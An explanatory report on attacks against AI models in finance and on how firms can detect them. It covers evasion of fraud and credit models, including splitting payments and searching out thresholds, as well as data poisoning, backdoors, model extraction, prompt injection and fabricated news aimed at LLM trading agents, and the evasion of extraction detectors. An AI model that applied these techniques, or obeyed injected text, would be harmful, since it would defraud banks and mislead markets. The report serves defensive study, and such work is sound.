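# Detecting attacks on AI systems in finance, and why few firms report doing it

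## What is an AI-specific intrusion, and how does it differ from hacking or fraud?

Banks, insurers, payment firms and investment firms use AI models to score transactions for fraud, decide on credit, check identities, trade and answer customers. An AI-specific intrusion is an attempt to make such a model err, leak information or act for an attacker by exploiting how it learns or processes inputs. The attacker may not need a stolen password or a flaw in the firm's software. The attack can arrive in a payment, a loan application or a chatbot message, all sent through channels the firm built for customers.

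Hacking ordinarily means getting into a computer system without permission, usually with a stolen credential or through a software flaw. Fraud means obtaining money or goods by deception. Both terms overlap with AI-specific intrusion. For example, a thief who tailors a card payment so that a bank's model approves it commits fraud by attacking the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems adversarial machine learning. It leaves attacks on the computers and platforms that run those systems to traditional cybersecurity.

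### One card payment's path through a fraud model

Suppose someone uses a bank's card to pay $480 for headphones in an online shop late at night. The bank receives the shop's request with the amount, the time, the merchant and some details of the device. It adds what it already knows about the card, such as average spending and usual hours of use. These values are the input to the fraud model.

The bank trained that model earlier on past payments, each labelled as fraud or genuine. An algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fitted the labels well. The model gives the headphones payment a score between 0 and 1.

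Thresholds turn the score into a decision. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, describes an arrangement with two of them. The bank approves a payment whose score S is at or below a lower threshold, blocks one at or above an upper threshold, and sends everything in between to an analyst. With toy thresholds of 0.30 and 0.90, a score of 0.55 puts the headphones in front of a person. Each automatic action has its own error rate:

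- for approvals, the share of approved payments that are fraud, Pr(fraud | S ≤ 0.30);
- for blocks, the share of blocked payments that are genuine, Pr(genuine | S ≥ 0.90).

*ARMS* (2020) describes live systems at two online merchants that had the same three outcomes, called accept, alert and decline. Analysts have time to review only a limited number of cases, so the card system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day.

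An analyst may confirm a fraud quickly, but other labels arrive later, through customers' disputes and chargebacks (reversals of card payments). Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the wait in card fraud at days or weeks. Regulated firms also check a changed model at length before they deploy it, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation. Some labels never arrive. Deng points out that the bank's own decisions affect which outcomes it can observe. If it blocks the headphones purchase, it may never find out whether the buyer was the cardholder.

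Eventually the bank retrains the model. *ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on fraud in business deposits, proposes a procedure that its developers had not yet deployed. A monitor would raise an alert when the 30-day average of the model's detection performance fell more than 5% from its baseline, or when important inputs shifted significantly. After staff approved the retraining, the system would take 12 months of labelled data, retrain the model and test it on held-back data. The 2018 card system learns faster, by combining a classifier trained on analysts' answers to recent alerts with another trained on labels that arrive later. In both designs, the payments a model handles are later used to train its replacement.

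### Where the attacks enter

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts seventeen kinds of attack into similar stages, from training and updating through live use to monitoring and feedback. Five broader types cover most attacks.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a bank gathers for training or retraining so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, the attacker might get a run of fraudulent payments labelled "genuine" in the records, and the next model would then tend to give similar payments low fraud scores. In model poisoning, a related attack, the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of its data, for example by tampering with a model the bank gets from a supplier.

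A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. An attacker plants it during training and uses it after deployment. For example, a model might score payments normally but always return a low score when an unusual combination of amount and merchant code appears. The trigger has to be rare in normal business, since frequent errors would expose the backdoor. Because the trigger is rare, an accuracy test on ordinary payments is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

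In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged but alters an input it will score, so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. If the $480 payment would score 0.93, a thief might vary the amount, hour and shop until a purchase scores 0.28 and passes without review. The thief cannot freely rewrite the cardholder's history, and so can manipulate only part of the input. The technique is older than most AI in banking. NIST cites demonstrations against spam filters from 2004.

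In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and records the answers to copy the model or learn its decision rule. A numerical score reveals much more than a bare "approved" or "declined". The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can use it to work out in private how to evade the original, then send the bank only inputs that are likely to work.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the application joins the bank's instructions and outsiders' text into a single input. A conventional fraud scorer is not a language model, so prompt injection becomes possible only if the bank adds one, such as an assistant that reads the file on the disputed headphones and drafts a summary for the analyst. The attacker can type the text into a chat or leave it in a document that the assistant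 will later retrieve. The damage can be larger if the bank uses an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to search records or start a payment, for example.

### Attacks on AI, failures of AI and attackers who use AI

Writing on AI risk in finance often doesn't separate these attacks from other dangers. In its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Japanese Bankers Association asked the FSB to separate three categories: attacks on or misuse of AI systems themselves, technology and operational risks that arise from using AI, and the use of AI by attackers. It said the three involve different actors and attack paths and need different controls.

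The headphones payment can illustrate all three. A thief who adjusts the payment to get past the fraud model is attacking an AI system. If the model wrongly blocks honest customers because their habits have changed, or stops working because an outside provider has suspended it, the bank has an operational problem with no attacker. If a criminal uses a language model to write the email that tricks the cardholder into giving up the card number, that is an AI-enabled attack, which means any attack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target.

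Even specialist documents do not always clearly separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. FS-ISAC's *Financial Services and AI* (2024), from the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, lists "AI poisoning" under criminals' use of AI and data poisoning under their targeting of AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which is based on 42 interviews, found that participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" means. The Treasury has since published a lexicon of AI terms for the sector, as ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) reported. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile divides the subject in a similar but not identical way, with separate areas for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks.

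The alarm in 2026 over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is mainly about attackers' use of AI. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concludes that these models can discover large numbers of software vulnerabilities, many of high or critical severity. This matters for banks and payment systems because they depend on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and on outside suppliers, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned G20 finance ministers about the speed, scale and sophistication of AI-enabled attacks, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. The IMF's main concern for financial stability is less new types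 of cyberattack than how much damage a breach can cause, which its summary calls the "blast radius".

These flaws are in ordinary software, such as a payment server or a code library, so a bank with no AI would face the same danger. The one connection to AI is that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server hosting a fraud model can then reach the model. But fixing every such flaw would not stop a customer from sending the model a carefully chosen payment.

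Some practitioners doubt that AI risks need their own category. Many people the U.S. Treasury interviewed in late 2023 believed that most risks related to AI tools do not go beyond traditional software vulnerabilities and the familiar tactics for exploiting them. This view fits AI-written phishing and AI-assisted searches for software flaws quite well, but it fits evasion poorly because the software under attack runs exactly as its programmers intended.

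### Hard cases

A criminal logs in with an employee's stolen password and tampers with the file that holds a fraud model's weights. The entry is hacking, and ordinary security tools have a fair chance of catching it through an odd login or an unexpected change to a file. Deleting the file would be sabotage, while changing the weights so that certain payments pass is model poisoning in NIST's terms. The Treasury's definition of data poisoning also covers direct corruption of weights. An incident of this second kind is best recorded as both hacking and model poisoning, because closing the stolen account does not repair the model.

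Sources disagree about whether deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a face or voice, count as attacks on AI systems. Zeng and colleagues count a deepfake shown to an identity check as an attack on financial AI, while the Treasury treats impersonation separately from threats to AI systems. The classification depends on whether the deepfake targets a person or an AI system. In 2024 fraudsters reportedly used a deepfake to pose as a company's chief financial officer and tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million. That attack was AI-enabled but not AI-specific, because it deceived a person. A deepfake that fools an automated face-matching model is both. Holding a stolen photograph up to the model's camera is AI-specific but not AI-enabled, because it attacks the model without using AI.

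A fraudster who learns a model's limits by trial and error is carrying out an AI-specific intrusion, even if they know nothing about machine learning, because they use the system's answers to choose the next input. In what NIST calls a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and works through interfaces open for normal use. A thief who tries a stolen card once and gets through has only benefited from an ordinary model error. Discovering a fixed rule, such as a $500 limit written by hand, does not count either, because no learned behaviour is involved. The boundary is hard to apply in practice because the bank may record all of these cases as card fraud, which is accurate but does not distinguish between them.

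Natural drift is change over time, without an attack, in the data a model sees or in how those data relate to the outcome. For example, customers spend more in December, or a new payment app alters the usual hours of purchase. Such drift falls under operational risk, but attacks can leave the same statistical traces. Evasion changes which payments are fraudulent, and poisoning changes what the model learns, so Solozobov discusses both as adversarial forms of drift. *ARMS* reports that the relation between payments and fraud shifted over six months at the two merchants it studied, and attributes the shift to "the adversarial setting and other factors". A falling detection rate alone does not show how much of the fall is due to attacks and how much to natural drift.

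### Detection, prevention, testing and robustness

Detecting an attack means noticing that one is under way or has already happened. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*, the detection section of NIST's draft profile calls for firms to find and analyse possible attacks through continuous monitoring and analysis of adverse events. Three other kinds of work are easy to confuse with detection.

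Prevention keeps an attack from reaching the model or succeeding. For instance, a bank can restrict who may write to the training data or hide the numerical score from outsiders. In testing, the bank looks for weaknesses under conditions it controls. In red teaming, a structured form of testing, staff or contractors often attack the system as an adversary would. The results cover only the attacks tried on the version tested, so they don't show whether a real attacker was active last week.

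Robustness is a model's ability to give correct answers despite manipulation. One common method, adversarial training, generates manipulated examples, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. NIST notes that this can reduce accuracy, and that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

A bank with a robust model can block an attack without learning that it was attacked. Suppose the model gives a manipulated payment a score of 0.95 and the bank blocks it. The records show only one more blocked payment. A detector might instead flag a suspicious series after two payments have gone through. The bank has lost some money, but it can now close the account, look for related ones and keep the affected payments out of the next training set.

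### What an ordinary intrusion detector watches

A firm's security operations centre is the team that watches its systems for intrusions and responds to alerts. The team relies on tools that record network connections, logins and activity on files and programs. Some tools compare these records with signatures, the patterns of known attacks. Others raise an alert when a user or machine behaves differently from usual.

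Suppose a real customer applies for a loan, having adjusted the entries over several attempts so that the bank's credit model will approve it. The customer connects from a familiar phone and enters the right password and security code. Every field holds a permitted value, the application contains no malicious code, and the server changes only the files it changes for every applicant. The security checks all correctly pass the application. The customer has manipulated the model by choosing values to suit its decision rule, and a tool that watches networks, logins and files has no information about that rule. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers of financial AI in general often work through legitimate channels and need not trigger any immediate anomaly.

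Ordinary tools catch careless versions, such as a script that submits ten thousand applications in an hour, because the traffic is unusual whatever the applications contain. A patient attacker who makes a few attempts a week doesn't produce unusual traffic. To detect that attacker, the bank needs a record of each input, its score, the resulting decision and the account behind it, kept long enough to compare attempts. It also needs to know which version of the model was running, which *ChequeMark* proposes adding to the log of every prediction.

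## How are the inputs to fraud, credit and trading models manipulated, and can a firm notice?

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the cheapest feasible change to an input that moves the model's score below the threshold for blocking. Write x for the original input, f(x) for its score, τ for the threshold, and F(x) for the set of inputs the attacker could actually submit in place of x. The attacker's problem is then to

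minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < τ and x′ ∈ F(x),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The cost can include money, effort and the risk of losing a stolen card. For a credit model that approves high scores, the inequality runs the other way.

### A toy fraud model

Suppose a bank scores payments with a logistic model that has three inputs:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (amount in thousands of dollars) + 1.5 × (new payee) + 1.2 × (new device).

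The last two inputs are 1 if true and 0 if not. The model converts z into a fraud probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 0.5 when z is 0. The bank blocks a payment if z is 0 or more. It treats a payee as new for the first week.

A thief who has taken over a customer's account wants to send $2,000 to a new payee from a new device. The model gives z = −3 + 1.6 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 1.3, a fraud probability of 0.79, and the bank blocks the payment. The thief can't avoid the payee being new, but can choose the amount, and can use the customer's phone if it has malware on it. The bank would still block $2,000 from the customer's phone or $500 from the new device, since each has z = 0.1. But four payments of $500 from the customer's phone would each have z = −1.1 and pass. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) also gives splitting a large transaction into small ones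 as its example of evasion in finance.

The bank can respond by replacing the amount with the running total sent to that payee:

| Payment | Running total | z using the single amount | z using the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | $1,000 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | $1,500 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | $2,000 | −1.1 | 0.1 (blocked) |

The bank now blocks the fourth payment, after the thief has sent $1,500. A thief who knows about the running total can stop just short of $1,875, where z reaches 0, and send the rest to a second payee. The bank could add up payments to all new payees, but it would also block some customers who have just moved house and are paying a landlord, a removal firm and a plumber in the same week.

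### How financial data differ from images

Most evasion methods come from research on image classifiers, where the attacker can usually alter every pixel, query the model many times and keep the change too small for a person to see. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) explain in *FRAUD-RLA* why card fraud is different. They divide payment fields into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster does not know, such as the card's past payments. The fraudster sees only whether the payment went through, not the model's score. Every test is also a real attempt, and a failed one may get the card blocked.

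Analysts look at only a few suspicious payments, so an attacker's changes to a payment do not have to be invisible to people. A fraudster can cut the amount by 90% if that gets the payment through.

Financial fields also have to agree with each other. The monthly instalment on a loan of L dollars, at monthly interest rate r over t months, is

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is $332. If an attacker lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment alone, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment should now be $299. A card also cannot be 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard, but an attack method designed for pixels may well produce such a record.

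*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these rules matter. An earlier benchmark, TabularBench, included attacks that follow such rules and a large leaderboard of neural networks for tables of data, but it was not specific to fraud. *FraudBench* covers four public datasets on card fraud, online payment fraud and loan default. In its main experiments, the attacker knew everything about the neural network.

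On data from the US lender Lending Club, an attack that ignored the rules for a valid loan record produced on average only 3.7 valid records that changed the model's answer, because it generated impossible records. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step and altered only fields that a borrower can influence, it produced 2,832 against the same model, from a test set of roughly 26,800 loans. A tester who used only the first attack might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that keeping altered records valid added little to the running time, so following the rules need not slow an attacker down much.

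The results for online payments were quite different. Enforcing valid categories raised the number of successful valid records from 0 to 94, but restricting the attacker to fields an outsider controls cut it to about 4. Zeng, Bi and colleagues say the results differ because the loan model relied on fields that borrowers can influence, while the payment model relied mostly on fields that the platform holds. A firm can therefore estimate part of its exposure before building a detector, by measuring how far an outsider could move the score by changing only the fields they control.

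### Experiments on payments and credit

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) used data from three large financial institutions in an early study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. They attacked neural networks that use a client's purchase history to predict the client's age group, whether the client will leave, or whether the client will default on a loan. The attacker could not see the target model but trained a substitute on a separate 35% of the same data, found purchases that would mislead the substitute, and added them to the end of the client's history.

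Six added purchases changed the default model's answer for 56% of clients. In one of the age datasets, two purchases changed 88% of answers. The amount spent made little difference because the model relied mainly on the type of merchant, so such an attack could be cheap. When the substitute model had a different design from the target, the share of changed answers for the default model fell to 36%. A real attacker would also struggle to get a third of a bank's data.

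Lunghi and colleagues removed the need for data. Their attacker starts with no examples and learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Here the reward is a payment that passes. The attacker knows how the bank builds its fields but not the model's weights. In simulated card data, where the attacker chose only the payment's own fields and did not know the history of the card or the shop, results depended heavily on the kind of model:

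- Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 frauds passed, and 97% of the first 4,000.
- Against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the figures were 24% and 28%.

The random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds in testing, so the attack raised that share by only about ten percentage points. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds, but the attack defeated it. A bank that compared the two models on past fraud alone would see no reason to prefer the forest. The forest did less well on a dataset of real European card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the fields fixed and half unknown, 64% of the first 4,000 frauds got past it, against 96% for the neural network. The dataset's fields are anonymised, though, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled.

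These experiments gave the attacker up to 4,000 attempts, far more than a thief with a handful of stolen cards would have. The high success rate against neural networks over the first 300 attempts is more worrying, since a criminal group with many cards could plausibly make 300 attempts.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also used Lending Club data and let the attacker change only fields under an applicant's control. It tested a logistic model and two neural networks, one of them a transformer. Before the attacks, the logistic model caught 76% of the borrowers who went on to default. An attack that shifts each field by a fixed amount in the most damaging direction cut this to 65%. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that changes the model's decision, cut it to 56% and the transformer's rate from 76% to 51%.

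The researchers call this damage moderate. *FraudBench* reports a worse result on the same lender's loans. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a model ranks every defaulter above every other borrower and about 0.20 for random ranking on this dataset, because 20% of the loans defaulted. The attack lowered the neural network's score from 0.308 to 0.105, so it ranked borrowers worse than chance. But that model was weak before the attack, and the two studies prepared the data and measured the damage differently. Both also limited changes by their statistical size instead of by what a lie would cost the applicant, so neither shows how often real applicants could succeed.

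### Trading models and identity checks

A trading model gets much of its input from a public market, where anyone can place an order. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on Nasdaq order books, which list the current offers to buy and sell a share. The models used one minute of data to predict whether the price of Ford, General Electric or Nvidia would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they were test models rather than serious trading systems.

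Orders designed to mislead one neural network, worth $24,000 on average, cut its accuracy on Ford stock from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth over $2 million cut accuracy by about three percentage points. To design the misleading orders, however, the attacker had to know the model and see the whole minute of trading in advance.

The researchers then tested the attack without either advantage. They computed a single pattern of orders on one model and used it on models and market data it had not been made for. A pattern computed on one type of neural network made another type produce the attacker's chosen wrong forecast in 40% of the cases it would otherwise have got right, using orders equal to 0.8% of the shares on Ford's order book. Nvidia was much harder to attack even under the easier conditions, because its shares cost about $180 each at the time, so an attacker could make only coarse changes.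 The patterns resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often meaning to cancel them. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, and evidence of it may be easier to find in the order records than in the victim's model.

Newer trading systems also read news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews an experiment that altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.7 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case. Software can find these characters by checking the text's encoding, but that check won't catch a false sentence written in ordinary characters.

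*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested fabricated news and prompt injection on language models that trade shares. The attacker could only post in public. Over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, fabricated news changed the decision in 62% of cases and prompt injection in 14%. Two 30-word templates worked on every stock. Removing the named source or the word "BREAKING" from a fabricated news item cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. The main test agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at resisting fabricated facts. The 62% figure should be read with care, because the researchers counted any change in the number of shares as a success, and a trading agent is supposed to react to news.

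Identity checks are the closest to the original research because the model's input is an image the applicant supplies. Goldblum and colleagues cite earlier work that used adversarial changes to make a face recognition system mistake one person for another. An applicant has far more control over a photograph than over a credit record, so the constraints that protect some payment models give little protection here.

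### Detecting unusual inputs

The simplest kind of detector measures how far an input lies from normal data. The firm collects past inputs that it trusts and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each field varies and how the fields vary together. For each new input x, it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

It then sets a limit, for example one that only 1% of genuine inputs exceed, and sends anything beyond the limit to an analyst.

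Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.8 among normal applicants. One applicant has an income one standard deviation above the mean and asks for a loan one standard deviation above the mean, which gives a distance of about 1.1. Another asks for the same loan with an income one standard deviation below the mean, and the distance is about 3.2. Each field is equally ordinary in both applications, but the second combination is rare, and the matrix lets the detector account for that. The second applicant may be honest. If that applicant lies and claims the higher income, the distance falls to 1.1 and the alarm disappears. The detector usually misses a good lie because the false values form a common combination.

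For neural networks, researchers often calculate the distance from the network's internal values instead of the raw fields. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures the distance to the nearest class mean at each layer and combines the distances into one score. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without separate classes worked almost as well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, across four standard attacks on an image classifier, its detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one 88% to 98% of the time.

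Cruder checks can fail completely on financial data. Zeng, Bi and colleagues tried limiting values to within three standard deviations of the mean before the model scored them. This made no difference on the loan data, and it made the attacked model perform worse on online payments and simulated card payments. The limit was unlikely to catch this attack, which moved each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and didn't rely on extreme values.

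A firm can also train a detector on examples of attacks. Fursov and colleagues trained a second neural network to separate genuine purchase histories from manipulated ones, using equal numbers of each. The detector was right at least 97% of the time when the attack added purchases to the end of a history. Against one attack that replaced purchases within the history, its accuracy was between 42% and 66% (guessing would give 50%). This is fairly good news for banks, because a customer can add purchases but cannot rewrite old ones. However, one of the attacks the detector caught most easily used only a small range of merchant types, and all the attacks were designed to fool the main model without also trying to evade the detector.

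### Disagreement between models

A firm can also score each input with several models and look for disagreement. The models should differ in design, training data or fields, since copies of the same model would make the same mistakes. If the scores are unusually far apart, the firm sends the input to an analyst. In the toy example, the fourth $500 payment gets a fraud probability of 0.25 from the model that uses only the single amount and 0.52 from the model that uses the running total. An honest $500 payment would get 0.25 from both if it were the first to that payee.

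How well this works depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests for transfer by designing altered card payments to fool a logistic model and trying them on a random forest. In the trading experiments, patterns transferred well between neural networks, but Fursov and colleagues' attack on the default model weakened when the substitute and target models had different designs. Disagreement between models is more likely to reveal an attack that transfers poorly.

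Averaging the models' scores, by contrast, discards the evidence of disagreement. *FraudBench* averaged a logistic model, a tree-based model and a neural network. Under attack, the averaged model did much worse than the neural network alone on online payments, scoring 0.03 against 0.41, but it did better on a set of anonymised card payments.

A firm can also add randomness when its model answers, a type of defence described in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. This raises the number of queries an attacker needs. In a payment system, it would also mean treating identical honest payments differently, which a bank might find hard to explain to customers.

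### Consistency across fields and linked accounts

A consistency check looks for data that cannot all be true. A bank can recalculate a loan's instalment, confirm that an applicant has no more open accounts than total accounts, or compare a stated salary with the money that arrives each month. These checks need few resources, and some need no training data.

In *FraudBench*'s loan data, only about 0.1% of the successful records from an attack that ignored the data's rules happened to obey them, so a rule check would have rejected nearly all of these records. The same check would have passed every record from a second attack that followed the rules. If a rule's formula is published, an attacker can use it to calculate values that pass. Comparing the application with records that the attacker cannot edit is more useful, because a false salary must then agree with a bank statement or a credit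 bureau's file.

The bank can extend the same idea to linked accounts by grouping payments or applications that share a device, address, payee or bank account, and checking each group as a whole. In the toy example, this would connect the two payees of a thief who had split the $2,000 between them, if both accounts forwarded the money to the same place. Including history that the attacker cannot change can make a model harder to fool, but does not always do so. In Lunghi and colleagues' simulation, attacks on the random forest over 4,000 frauds succeeded 75% of the time when the attacker controlled every field and 28% when the histories of the card and the shop were out of reach. The neural network had the same histories among its inputs, but attacks on it succeeded 89% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second.

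For news, consistency means checking where a report came from and whether other outlets carry it. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that reads only the text can tell a fabricated report of an arrest from a genuine one in the same form. Having a group of models debate the news did not help much, as the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. Having one central model weigh the others' reports reduced this to 9%. To investigate an attack afterwards, a firm also needs to know which news items led to which trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that, of the systems it reviewed, only NextFund logs the path from evidence to trade.

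### Query sequences and model extraction

An attacker who cannot see the model has to learn from its answers, which leaves a pattern in the queries. When a loan applicant adjusts the entries over several attempts, the sequence looks unusual even though each application looks normal. An honest person correcting a form might produce a similar but shorter sequence. To detect these patterns, a firm groups queries by account or device, measures how each one differs from the earlier ones, and looks for small, systematic changes or clusters of attempts near the decision threshold.

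The same monitoring can reveal model extraction. In the toy model, anyone who sees the fraud probability p can recover z as ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula for z has four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen queries are enough to find them. If the bank reveals only "passed" or "blocked", the attacker has to search for the limit instead, and by halving the range each time could place the $1,875 limit to within $16 in about eight payments. Extracting a larger model takes many more queries, but *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) cites a 2016 demonstration by Tramèr and co-workers that attackers can extract even neural networks by fairly simple means.

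Making the scores less precise offers limited protection against copying. *ES Attack* (2020) trained copies of image classifiers from their answers to artificial images. When the owner rounded the scores, one copy's accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.3%. Revealing only the highest scores reduced it to 69.6%. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that defences that change the scores but keep the top answer do almost nothing against attackers who use only the top answer.

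The best-known detector of extraction is *PRADA* (2018). For each new query, it finds the smallest distance to the same client's earlier queries. In normal use, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers who generate queries by altering earlier ones distort this pattern, and the detector raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the curve. An attacker can avoid detection by mixing in dummy queries. Against one model that recognised road signs, this took 41,160 dummy queries on top of 6,680 useful ones, about seven times as many queries in total.

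Later attacks avoided the detector without that drawback. *D-ADD* reports that the detector works against attacks that mix real examples with altered ones but not against several newer methods, including one that queries the model with unrelated real images. *ES Attack* reports that the detector caught none of 300,000 artificial images and describes it as too slow for commercial use.

A bank has an advantage over the owners of these image models, because few customers make thousands of payments or loan applications. The reinforcement-learning attack on card fraud would need hundreds of attempts, many of them blocked early on when the target is a random forest. But the attempts could come from hundreds of different cards. If the bank cannot link the cards, it sees only one failed or successful payment on each and has no sequence to examine. The distances between bank customers' queries may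 also not follow a bell curve. *PRADA* warns that what counts as a normal query depends on how people use the model, and that detection suffers if the owner describes normal queries badly.

### Attackers who know the detector

The main objection to all these methods is that researchers have usually tested them against attackers who don't try to evade them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published detectors of manipulated images, assuming three levels of attacker knowledge. The weakest attacker did not know a detector existed. The second knew the detector's type and how it was trained, and the strongest also knew its parameters. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them. Five gave no extra protection, three gave slight protection, and two helped only on simple images.

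One of the ten detectors, for example, caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. In the terms used above, the detector adds only one constraint to the attacker's problem. The attacker must now find the cheapest feasible x′ such that f(x′) < τ and D(x′) is also below the alarm limit. If many inputs satisfy the first condition, some will probably satisfy both.

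Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε. This means that for a genuine input x, it either labels correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. One can then build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

1. Take an altered input x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
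2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the detector accepts, and use that label instead.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies in that region. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct. The search may take impossibly long, so nobody would use this classifier in practice, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Anyone who claims very good detection is therefore also claiming very good classification. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

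Constraints on financial data weaken this objection in some cases. The proof works for any measure of distance, so it still applies when the attacker can change only certain fields, but that limit can make robust classification easier than it is on photographs, where it is very hard. On the online payment data in *FraudBench*, restricting the attacker to an outsider's fields left the model's score at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without an attack. If the model already resists nearly all feasible changes, the theorem gives no reason to think that detecting them is hard. Accounting data may be similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) attacked the M-score, a widely used linear model for detecting accounting fraud, and found its accounting ratios more robust than image and language models, although nobody designed the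 ratios to resist such attacks.

On the loan data, by contrast, the attacker succeeded thousands of times while following every rule and changing only fields that borrowers can influence. Adversarial training raised the attacked model's score on those loans from 0.105 to 0.316, more than any other defence in the comparison. However, Niewzwaag and colleagues found that such training helped little against a different kind of corruption. Their logistic model even separated good and bad borrowers better under the attack it had trained on than on unaltered data. They attribute this to the fixed size of the changes, which the model had learned to recognise. An attacker could avoid this recognition by varying the size.

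These results also apply only partly to detectors that use several records, because they concern a detector that judges one input at a time. An attacker can adapt to a running total or a query monitor as well, but doing so takes more receiving accounts, more stolen cards or a longer wait. In the toy example, a thief who knows about the running total can take nearly $1,875 through one payee, and needs another receiving account for each further payee. The bank gains if those accounts cost the thief more than they bring in.

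Researchers have largely not tested whether real detectors impose such costs. Zeng and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on financial AI, note that researchers still validate many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. A more convincing test would give the attacker knowledge of how the detector works and a realistic number of cards or accounts. It would measure the money lost before the first alarm and the number of honest customers stopped in the process.

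## How are training data and supplied models corrupted, and can a firm notice?

Unlike evasion, data poisoning changes the model itself, through the records it learns from. Write D for a firm's genuine training records, P for the records an attacker adds, and L for the model's total error on a set of records. Training then chooses the weights θ that

minimise L(θ; D ∪ P)

instead of L(θ; D). The attacker picks P so that the resulting model makes a profitable mistake. The mistake may appear weeks after the attacker acted, and it usually lasts until the firm retrains the model without P.

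### Routes open in finance

Customers produce many of the training labels by disputing card payments or repaying loans. People who dispute genuine purchases add false "fraud" labels, and a fraud that nobody disputes is labeled genuine. Borrowers with invented identities can repay a series of small loans on time so that the next credit model gives similar applicants better scores. One person would barely change a model trained on millions of loans, so an attacker needs many accounts or a product with few past borrowers.

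Frequent retraining lets corrupted data reach a model sooner. A fraud model retrained every week may learn from frauds that nobody has disputed yet as if they were genuine payments.

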